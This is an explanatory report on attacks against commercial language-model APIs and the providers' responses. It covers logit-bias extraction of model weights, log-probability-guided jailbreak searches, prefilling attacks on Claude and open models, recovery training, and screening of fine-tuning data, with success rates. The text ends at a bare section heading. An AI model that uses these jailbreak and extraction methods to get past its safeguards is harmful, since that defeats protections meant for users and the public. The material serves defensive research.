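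OpenAI had started to calculate the returned log-probabilities before it applied the bias. In the earlier example, a bias of 10 still makes the model choose token i almost every time, but the API now returns the original log-probabilities, −0.018 for R and −4.018 for i if there are no other tokens. In a real vocabulary, a bias can no longer move a token into the top 20, so the customer sees the same 20 tokens every time for a given prompt. Twenty logits are far too few to measure a width in the thousands.

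This would have left a gap, because the API also reports the log-probability of the token the model chose. A customer could have forced the model to choose any token and read its original log-probability. OpenAI closed the gap by returning a placeholder, −9999.0, when the chosen token isn't among the 20 most likely, according to *chore(api): update docs*, an update to the documentation of its Python library. The placeholder reveals only that the token is unlikely. The same update raises the maximum number of log-probabilities from five to 20.

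The evidence that the attack caused this change is strong. Carlini and colleagues state that both companies acted in response to it, and they were well placed to know because most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. OpenAI made its change when the 90 days ran out, and it disabled exactly the combination of features that the attack needed. It also raised the number of log-probabilities it returned from five to 20, so it can't have been trying to withdraw the feature in general or to save the cost of providing it. It wasn't responding to the use of log-probabilities to search for jailbreaks either, because 20 of them help with that at least as much as five.

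OpenAI reportedly emailed some customers about the change but made no general announcement, so the researchers are the main source for its reasons. Carlini and colleagues give no exact date for Google's change and describe it only as a limit on requests that use both log-probabilities and logit bias.

Morris and colleagues showed in November 2023 that logit bias exposed hidden probabilities, yet customers could still combine logit bias with log-probabilities until March 2024. A private warning that outsiders could extract weights, with a publication date attached, therefore seems to have had more effect than the public paper, which was about hidden prompts. But OpenAI may have started on a fix earlier and only finished it in March.

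OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023. Its older API could return a customer's own prompt along with log-probabilities for every token in it. OpenAI stopped customers from combining these two options but still allowed each on its own. Carlini and colleagues cite this change as a precedent for their proposal but don't give OpenAI's reason for making it.

### The defences and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues considered eight defences. Four change the API or the model to prevent the attack or mislead the attacker, and the other four make the attack harder to carry out.

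| Defence | Effect on the attack | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Customers lose an established way to control output |
| Replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens | Prevents it | Customers can't make a token more likely |
| Redesign the last layer | Prevents it | The model needs a very large extra matrix |
| Add false dimensions to a finished model | Makes the model look wider than it is | The outputs contain a little random noise |
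| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't combine the two |
| Add noise to the logits | Prevents it if there is enough noise | The model becomes less useful |
| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | Keeps the attacker from collecting enough logits | The company has to track requests across all customers |
| Look for suspicious patterns of requests | Stops attackers it recognises | Attackers have often defeated such detectors |

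The redesigned last layer would pass through an intermediate list of numbers longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that requires a matrix of more than 10 billion weights, which is more than the entire smallest LLaMA model has. A limit on requests would have to cover all customers together, because one attacker can open many accounts, and keeping such records creates a privacy risk. The company would also have to set the limit independently of the model's real width, because otherwise the limit would reveal the width.

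The list does not include returning fewer log-probabilities because the researchers showed that they could still recover logits from an API that returned only one log-probability and allowed only a bias of 0 or −1. The results were less precise, but the researchers did not expect any company to adopt a restriction that tight.

OpenAI and Google both chose a version of the fifth defence. It was one of the least disruptive for customers, most of whom probably never used the two features together. But it did hurt some, including the customer who reported the change on 3 March. That customer had been using large biases to make the API show log-probabilities for a chosen set of tokens, which is useful when a model has to pick from a fixed list of labels.

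The defence makes the attack more expensive but not impossible, since a customer can still learn about logits from how a bias changes the model's output. If the attack became ten times as expensive, finding the widths of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and extracting their last layers would cost about $20,000 and $80,000. A rival company could still afford that, though it would deter a curious student. A much cheaper method is unlikely, because the researchers calculated that their best attack without log-probabilities was already within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum, under some simplifying assumptions about how logits are distributed.

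Finlayson and colleagues were more sceptical of relying on cost as a defence. Once someone has paid to map the space containing a model's outputs, they can publish the map, and anyone who has it needs far fewer requests to recover further outputs. They thought removing logit bias would work but would make the API much less useful. Only a model with a different kind of last layer, they thought, would stop the leak completely. They also doubted companies needed to do anything, since customers could use the same measurements to detect unannounced changes to a model.

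### What log-probabilities still reveal

OpenAI's change protected the last layer but still gave customers 20 exact log-probabilities for each token. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, that these are enough to reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had worked on the 2024 attack, also worked on this paper.

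Computers can store a number in 32 bits (the FP32 format) or save memory and time by using fewer. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent at most 65,536 different values, with wide gaps between them. A log-probability is a logit minus log S, which is the same for every token. The subtraction hides the gaps but leaves a pattern, just as subtracting $3.37 from 20 whole-dollar prices leaves them all ending in the same number of cents. To find the pattern, Zhang and colleagues looked for a single constant that would turn all 20 log-probabilities back into values that a given format can represent.

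Such a constant almost never exists by chance. According to the researchers' write-up, *precision extraction*, a BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting an eight-bit format, so the chance that 20 of them all fit is about 1 in 10^30. Using this method, the researchers found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini 2.0 models, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions. For each model, at least 97 of 100 prompts gave the same result.

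The researchers could check the method only on a small open model whose logits they had rounded themselves, where it sometimes confused two eight-bit formats. They could not verify the results for OpenAI and Google. The BF16 results are probably more reliable than the FP32 ones, because any 32-bit adjustment to the logits before the softmax step would make a coarser format look like FP32. The method does not reveal the precision of a model's other layers.

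Zhang and colleagues call this a relatively minor leak. It could reveal that a company had quietly switched to a cheaper way of running a model, but it exposes no weights, and adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities would stop it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* presents a method for reconstructing hidden prompts, which are more sensitive, from log-probabilities over several steps of an answer. Like the 2024 attack, the method relies on the fact that a model's outputs lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, but it uses this fact to compress the probabilities without losing information.

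According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer provide log-probabilities for their most advanced models "due to other known vulnerabilities". They cite no statement from any of the companies, and Anthropic's API had not been vulnerable to the 2024 attack. Their claim is therefore much weaker evidence of why the companies restricted the feature than the record of March 2024. Other providers still offer log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and most of the providers behind them returned 20 per token.

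## 2024: jailbreaks that use log-probabilities and prefilled answers

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in March 2024 to protect their models' weights, but the changes did little to prevent jailbreaks. In April, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that log-probabilities helped attackers jailbreak OpenAI's models and that prefilling let them jailbreak Anthropic's with very little effort. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to offer these features.

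### From gradients to log-probabilities

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the method behind the log-probability attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It keeps altering the suffix to raise the log-probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing to help. GCG does not score the rest of the answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply.

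A 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary allow 640,000 single-token changes, far too many to test at every step. GCG instead uses a gradient to estimate, in a single calculation, how much each change would raise or lower the score. The estimates are rough, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on 512 changes from the shortlist, keeps the best one and starts again. Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights because it means working backwards through the model's layers.

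On open models, a single suffix developed on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. On closed models, Zou and colleagues could only reuse suffixes developed on open ones. At least one of these suffixes worked for 86.6% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of those to GPT-4, but for only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication.

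Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that only the shortlist depends on the gradient. To choose the best change from the list, an attacker needs only the score, which can be obtained from an API that returns log-probabilities. The attacker can draw up the shortlist with an open model or make changes at random. Random changes take more queries, though fewer than one might expect, because the gradient was already a weak guide.

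Log-probabilities let an attacker detect small improvements with far fewer queries. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model agrees to a harmful request 0.010% of the time, and a small change to the suffix raises this to 0.012%. An attacker who sees only the answers would need about two million of them for each version to be reasonably sure of the difference. With log-probabilities, the difference is visible after one query to each version, because the log-probability of an opening that agrees to the request rises from −9.21 to −9.03.

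Hayase and colleagues used this approach to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo produce exact harmful sentences, which is harder than getting any harmful answer. They succeeded with 86.0% of 574 sentences, spending at most 20 cents on each and $80 in total. About 28% of the sentences required no search. A similar search could also get harmful text past OpenAI's moderation classifier.

The cost of such a search depends partly on what the API returns. According to *PAL* (2024), which describes a similar attack, the search would need about half as many queries if the API returned every log-probability instead of only the top few. An API that scored a whole target answer at once would make the search cheaper still, but at the time only Google's PaLM 2 offered this.

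Both attacks used logit bias to uncover log-probabilities that OpenAI's API didn't show, so the March 2024 change affected them too. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that it had made the two attacks ineffective, but Hayase and colleagues reported that in May 2024 they could still infer the hidden values by a slower and much more expensive method. The change's effect on these attacks was probably a side effect of protecting the weights.

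### The attacks on GPT and Claude models

Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't need logit bias. They used 50 requests from the test set that Zou and colleagues had built for GCG, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counted as a success. They wrote a prompt template that could hold any of the requests, and adapted it to some of the models. If the prompt wasn't enough, they added a suffix and changed a few of its tokens at random, up to 10,000 times, keeping each change that raised the log-probability of an agreeable first word. To save queries, they started the search for harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

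| Model | Attack success rate, prompt alone | With a search guided by log-probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% |

The researchers added GPT-4o in a later version of the paper. Their standard prompt never worked on it, so they wrote a new one and refined it using log-probabilities, which therefore contributed to the 72% success rate as well. Log-probabilities made no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their value to an attacker is clearest with GPT-4 Turbo, where they raised the success rate from 28% to 96%.

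The limit of 20 log-probabilities per token hindered the search little, because the researchers could usually word the prompt so that the word signalling agreement appeared among the top 20. Random variation was a bigger problem. When they sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, the log-probabilities still varied, which sometimes hid whether a change had helped. The search succeeded anyway, so a developer who wanted to stop it with noise would have to add more than OpenAI's systems produced unintentionally.

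Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run the search on Claude and instead tried a suffix they had found using GPT-4. With up to 100 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 100% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% for Claude 3 Haiku and 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but zero for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Log-probabilities from OpenAI's API had helped the researchers attack Anthropic's models, which Anthropic could not prevent by restricting its own API.

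Prefilling worked on all of them and needed no search. The researchers began Claude's answer with a sentence agreeing to the request. The table shows the effects of this opening and their special prompt separately. They tried each request once, except in the last column.

| Model | Special prompt, no prefill | Prefill, no special prompt | Both | Both, up to ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
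| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports a 100% success rate for every Claude model, but there were large differences between them. Prefilling accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on the three Claude 3 models, but it added nothing on a single attempt against Claude 2.0, where the special prompt already worked. Claude 2.1 reached 100% only after 100 attempts, and some of those successes were false because GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave perfect scores to answers that repeated the prompt's outline without filling it in. A simpler judge that followed fixed rules put Claude 2.1 at 86% and the other models in the table at between 86% and 98%. The researchers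 also acknowledged that an answer with a perfect score might not be useful to a criminal. Even so, an attacker who could write one sentence of an answer could get past most of the refusals of Anthropic's best models.

### Why prefilling works

Qi, Panda and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer explains why one sentence was enough. By the chain rule of probability,

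`P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)`

The percentages below are invented to compare safety training that reduces only the first factor with training that reduces both.

| Invented model | Harmful opening | Harmful continuation after that opening | Harmful answer without an attack | Harmful answer with the opening prefilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
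| No safety training | 60% | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| Safety training of the first tokens | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 80% |
| Safety training of the whole answer | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% | 5% |

Without an attack, the two safety-trained models look equally safe, because a test of 330 harmful requests would probably find no harmful answer from either. But prefilling sets the first factor, the chance of a harmful opening, to 1. The chance of a harmful answer then equals the second factor, which is 80% for one model and 5% for the other. A suffix search also raises the first factor, but does so by adding text to the request. If it raised the chance of a harmful opening from 0.1% to 90%, the two models would give harmful answers 72% and 4.5% of the time, respectively.

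*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured a model's internal state and found that, after a prefilled opening, the model represents a harmful request as harmful just as strongly as it does the requests it refuses. This is evidence that prefilling does not work by making the request appear harmless to the model. A model without safety training depended on the prefilled words in the same way, so the attack seems to exploit language models' ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. When the researchers artificially restored the internal state that goes with refusing, early in the answer, the model refused 74% of the time.

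### Training models to recover from a bad start

If the second factor is the problem, a developer can train the model to reduce it. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests in the recovery training that cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat to below 5%. They trained the model to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

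The training helped less against GCG, whose success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. A plausible reason is that a prefill supplies only the opening of the answer, while GCG's suffix stays in the model's input throughout and may weaken later refusals too. A third attack samples answers under unusual settings until one doesn't start with a refusal. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

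An attacker can respond by writing a longer opening. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested prefills of up to thousands of tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. To get enough harmful text, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model that answered every harmful request they gave it. They then prefilled Google's Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of that model's answers, five times the length that Qi and colleagues had trained for. The original Gemma refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, while a version with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Recovery training still helped at this length, but it no longer came close to stopping the attack.

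Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues considered strongly trained in this respect, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. The models probably did somewhat better than these rates suggest, because the researchers only searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal words. A model that changed the subject or refused later would have counted as a failure.

Their own remedy does not change the model's weights. The system inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn at regular intervals, which prompts the model to reconsider as if it were starting a new answer. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500-token prefills. For open models, they also trained a small classifier on the model's internal state at the marker, which detected almost every harmful continuation. Like the measurements in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, this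 suggests that the models detected the harm but continued generating the text.

When a model reasons before answering, an attacker may also be able to write the start of its reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting the first 200 words of another model's unsafe reasoning and letting each model continue. The paper compared ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good final answers, with a version in which half the safety and over-refusal prompts came with misleading reasoning that the model had to overcome. On plain harmful requests, a model with 14 billion weights gave safe answers 99.0% of the time after either kind of training. With unsafe reasoning inserted, it gave safe answers 80.5% of the time after ordinary training and 98.1% after the modified version, so the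 difference appeared only when someone else wrote the beginning, as in the invented table above.

The improvement also held when the researchers inserted the unsafe reasoning three times in a row. After the third attempt, a smaller model was safe 69.7% of the time with ordinary training and 97.4% with recovery training. Adding misleading reasoning to every safety example worked less well than adding it to half of them, apparently because the model never learned to begin safely by itself.

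Two papers from 2026 report partial success with other training methods. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* lowered the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, although its method wasn't designed for prefilling and some models may still need training specifically against it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained models in stages and found that they resisted prefilling better. Its measure of how strongly safety training suppresses harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

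Developers of open models don't seem to have solved the problem in practice. In the largest test so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models with 179 harmful requests, most of them about weapons of mass destruction. Each kind was tried five times, for a total of 115 attempts per request. For nearly all the recent large models, at least one attempt succeeded on almost every request. Counting any single success favors the attacker, but the researchers also made 115 attempts per request without prefilling. Most models resisted those far better, though DeepSeek-R1 still answered 83% of the requests. Larger models were no safer than small ones.

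There were some signs of progress. A generic agreeable opening worked on only 19.6% of requests on average, and attackers needed more elaborate text to reach about 70%. The safety of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B depended heavily on its reasoning before it answered. It complied with only 25% of requests when the researchers prefilled its reasoning, but with at least 99% when they bypassed the reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer.

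### What the developers did at the time

Anthropic kept prefilling available and kept promoting it. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a version of its prefilling guide that they read on 11 September 2024, five months after they first published the attack. In an edition of the guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic called prefilling a "unique ability" and a "powerful technique" and did not warn about misuse. The company almost certainly knew about the research, because it had given the team free access to Claude for the tests.

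By 2025, Anthropic let customers use prefilling except with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. Its guide still told them that "a little prefilling goes a long way". Peng and colleagues cite the guide, as they read it in September 2025, as evidence that commercial APIs let customers prefill a model's reasoning, but the guide rules that out for Claude.

Anthropic's guide doesn't explain the exception. The reason may have been technical, because a customer who prefills an answer writes the start of it before the model has done the reasoning that should come first. The GPT-OSS results suggest a safety reason as well, but Struppek and colleagues published them later, and nothing connects the exception to the 2024 attack. Customers could also still prefill the same models with extended thinking switched off, which makes a safety reason less likely. Anthropic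 didn't remove prefilling from new models until 2026.

It could also have kept prefilling and screened the results. Zhang and colleagues gave two safety classifiers, from Meta and IBM, the harmful requests together with the 500-token prefills, and the classifiers flagged between 91.0% and 99.6% of them. But Meta's classifier also wrongly flagged 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A classifier that runs only on the complete answer may also flag it too late if the customer is already reading it.

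OpenAI didn't offer prefilling, so it only had to decide about log-probabilities, and in this period it mostly expanded access to them. It had known about GCG since before July 2023, yet that December it began returning log-probabilities for its chat models. In March 2024 it raised the maximum number it would return, a month after Hayase and colleagues and *PAL* had described searches that relied on them. GPT-4o, released in May, also returned log-probabilities.

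OpenAI's earlier restriction on log-probabilities for the customer's own prompt fits the timing better. Hayase and colleagues date it to around September 2023, two months after Zou and colleagues published GCG. Those log-probabilities would have let an attacker score a whole target answer in one query. But Hayase and colleagues give no reason for the change, and the timing alone is weak evidence that GCG prompted it.

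Neither they nor Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a developer saying it withdrew log-probabilities because of jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that Anthropic's refusal to provide log-probabilities is "in line with" Claude's high level of safety, but this is their own interpretation.

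## 2024 to 2026: screening uploaded training data

Companies that sold fine-tuning were adding checks to it while customers could still prefill Claude's answers and read GPT's log-probabilities. These checks can happen before training, once the new model is ready, and while the customer is using the model. OpenAI and Microsoft eventually checked at all three stages, but they publish few details. Much of what outsiders know comes from customers whose fine-tuning jobs failed and from researchers who tried to get harmful jobs through.

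### What OpenAI checks

When OpenAI launched the service in August 2023, it said it screened training data with its Moderation API and a filter built on GPT-4. A later form of training, reinforcement fine-tuning, rewards good answers instead of supplying them. OpenAI's guide to it, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, mentions only "an automated screening process". The screening begins when the customer starts a job and also covers the file of test questions. Customers can reuse a file that has passed in further jobs without delay.

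OpenAI rejects the whole file if the screening finds too many violations. According to an error message that a customer posted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or was an attempt to create outputs that would violate them. The wording implies that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples, but the message doesn't specify how many.

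In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's public Moderation API on Nvidia's HelpSteer, a dataset of ordinary helpful answers. It flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a passage about the fear of death, yet OpenAI accepted the dataset for training. By contrast, a customer reported in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that OpenAI rejected a file even after they removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the Moderation API had flagged. The fine-tuning filter evidently works differently from the public one, so OpenAI's support staff weren't giving very useful advice when they told customers to check their data with the Moderation API first.

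OpenAI treats images differently. Its *Vision fine-tuning* lists people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated programs) as forbidden content, and OpenAI drops images that contain them and trains on the rest. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to be an OpenAI engineer wrote that only customers at a high enough "trust tier" could train on images of people. The same person later explained that this meant reviewing the use cases of large and small partners.

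Customers had to prove much less to fine-tune on text. In 2024, OpenAI opened GPT‑4o fine-tuning to every paying developer (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*). It promised to monitor how customers used their fine-tuned models, in addition to running automated safety tests.

OpenAI later described a test that each fine-tuned model must pass before its owner can use it. The test covers 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and illicit acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI doesn't disclose the pass thresholds or the test questions, and some categories are hard to interpret. For example, "advice" means advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Egler and colleagues cite this part of OpenAI's guide as they read it in September 2025, so the test existed by then.

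OpenAI doesn't link any of these checks to a published attack in its descriptions of them. The apparent engineer wrote that the company had kept its error messages vague "to prevent abuse", so OpenAI was expecting people to probe the filter, but this is weak evidence that any particular paper influenced the checks.

### What Microsoft checks

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and applies its own checks. It announced them on 21 May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public after six months of private trials. AliciaFrame (2024) wrote in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that Microsoft added the checks because customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and because it wanted to stop bad actors from adapting models on purpose.

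Qi and colleagues had demonstrated both dangers seven months earlier. Microsoft's post doesn't cite them, and the company might have thought of these problems anyway because it was about to offer GPT-4 fine-tuning. But Microsoft gave safety as its reason, which is better evidence of a link to the published attacks than OpenAI's silence.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, classifiers screen the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if they find content above a set severity. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model and scores its answers in the same four categories. Customers can't deploy a model that scores too high, and they can't change the thresholds.

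Azure's categories omit malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, the areas where harmless training data weakened refusals most in the 2023 experiments. A model could therefore become much more willing to help with fraud and still pass Azure's checks, unless the classifiers cover more than their names suggest.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged text | Rejects files with "too many" violating examples | Fails jobs with content above a set severity |
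| Test of the finished model | 13 categories | 4 categories |
| Checks during use | Monitors usage | Filters content, with changes for approved customers |
| Charge when the model fails | Bills reinforcement training by training time, but not the safety tests | None |
| Details not given | Current classifiers, number of flags allowed, pass thresholds | Severity limit, acceptable rate of harmful answers |

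Approval to change the filters on a deployed Azure model doesn't relax the check on training data. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had such approval but couldn't train a classifier because Azure had flagged its data 70 times for violence. The organisation needed the flagged examples to teach the classifier what to look for. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Azure had rejected data for violence that OpenAI's Moderation API had passed.

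Microsoft has also restricted who can train its most capable models. In May 2026, it announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available, but only as a "gated" service (Microsoft, 2026).

### Google and Amazon

In July 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported that Amazon's Bedrock platform had a moderation system for fine-tuning and that Google's Vertex AI did not. The paper cautioned that Google's separate Gemini API behaved quite differently in safety tests. Google may have added screening since then. It has extended fine-tuning to newer models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

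Customers could fine-tune a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service on 10 July, and it became generally available on 1 November. Bedrock's training-data filter flagged book passages that Murphy and colleagues had chosen as benign data. Many novels contain violence and sex, so the filter may have been working as Amazon intended.

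AWS's rules for monitoring models in use, set out in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, differ by model. Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it for abuse. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. In a post for public-sector customers, AWS acknowledged that such safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need", giving the example of police analysts who have to read threats.

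### How small error rates add up

Even a very accurate filter can reject most honest customers if a single flagged example is enough to reject a file. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The probability that it rejects a clean file of 1,000 examples is

`1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632`

or about 63%. The figure is 9.5% for 100 examples and almost 100% for 10,000. To reject only 1% of clean files with 1,000 examples, the filter would have to make no more than about one mistake per 100,000 examples.

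The developer can instead tolerate a few flags. The table assumes the same filter and the same file of 1,000 harmless examples.

| Flags needed to reject the file | Clean files rejected |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 26.4% |
| 3 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0.06% |

Accepting datasets with up to five flagged examples nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also lets through five openly harmful examples. In 2023, ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The developer can avoid this trade-off only by making the filter more accurate or adding another kind of check.

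The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a filter tends to make its mistakes on particular subjects. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of the examples from 2% of customers and none from everyone else. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but a filter that rejects files for a single flag now rejects about 2% of clean files instead of 63%. However, it rejects those customers' files every time. The complaints in OpenAI's forum resemble this pattern, as they came from an academic classifying political statements, someone working with election campaign emails, and a developer training a model on moderation examples.

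False flags do much less harm when the developer drops the flagged examples and trains on the rest, as OpenAI does with images, than when it rejects the whole job. One customer in the image thread estimated that OpenAI had wrongly dropped about 100 of 22,000 images, or 0.45%. At that rate, a customer with 1,000 clean images would lose four or five of them, but rejecting every job with a flagged image would block about 99% of such sets. Another customer, however, reported an error rate of almost 80%, and dropping examples doesn't help if most of the data is lost. Dropping examples also gives attackers a usable model whenever some of their harmful examples get through.

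Developers face a similar choice about how specific to make their error messages. Azure's messages name the type of harm and have a place for the line numbers of the offending examples. OpenAI's text filter doesn't identify the lines, and customers described splitting their files to find the problem by trial and error. Precise messages save honest customers this work, but attackers can also learn from them what to change.

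### Whether the screening improved

OpenAI seems to have screened fine-tuning data more strictly for its newer models. In 2023, its service accepted all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Once customers could fine-tune GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, several reported that OpenAI rejected files it had accepted for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These complaints are unverified, but they agree with one another.

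A stricter filter is not necessarily better at detecting attacks. Murphy and colleagues found in July 2025 that every fine-tunable model they tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was still vulnerable, although modern moderation blocked or weakened earlier attacks. However, Egler and colleagues found that a copy of the identity-changing attack from 2023 still got past OpenAI's checks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI may have kept the looser filter for that older model.

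*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that filtering examples one at a time cannot be sufficient, because a dataset can teach harmful behaviour even if every example in it is harmless. If this is right, a more accurate filter would wrongly block fewer honest customers and stop careless attackers, but a determined attacker would still get past it.

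### Measuring the alternatives

Egler and colleagues compared several detection methods that go beyond checking examples one at a time. They fine-tuned 13 GPT models through OpenAI's service. Eight of the datasets were attacks from earlier research, chosen because their examples look harmless individually. The other five were legitimate: HelpSteer, the everyday instructions in Alpaca, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and programming lessons that contain insecure code.

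An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with ordinary instructions and no special training, then audited each model and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers varied the agent's tools and ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of legitimate ones. The table shows the share of the 160 audits in which the agent caught the harmful model, at three false-alarm rates.

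| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and question the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read, question, and get summaries of the whole dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Read, question, and run a tailored safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
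| Use all of these and write programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

All eight harmful models had already got past OpenAI's safeguards. The detection rates therefore measure how often a further check would catch attacks that OpenAI missed. They would probably be higher for all attacks, many of which are crude.

### Checks across a whole dataset

A human or AI reviewer who reads a few examples from a large file will probably miss harmful ones if there are not many. If ten of 1,000 examples are harmful, a random sample of 20 contains none of them about 82% of the time. Egler and colleagues therefore had a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the file in blocks of 100 examples and report anything suspicious. Another copy of the model summarised the reports for the auditor.

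At a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor caught 43.7% of the harmful models with these summaries and 20.3% without them. The summaries also let it find an attack that it almost always missed without them. Egler and colleagues give no separate price for this step, but a file of 1,000 examples needs ten block reports and a file of 50,000 needs 500, so the cost rises in proportion to the file's size.

This doesn't fully answer Davies and colleagues' objection, because Haiku was still mainly searching for bad examples. It was told to return the suspicious lines word for word, though it could see the lines around them. A dataset in which no line looks suspicious would be harder to catch this way, and the auditor had its lowest detection rate on an attack of that kind.

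### Safety examples in the training data

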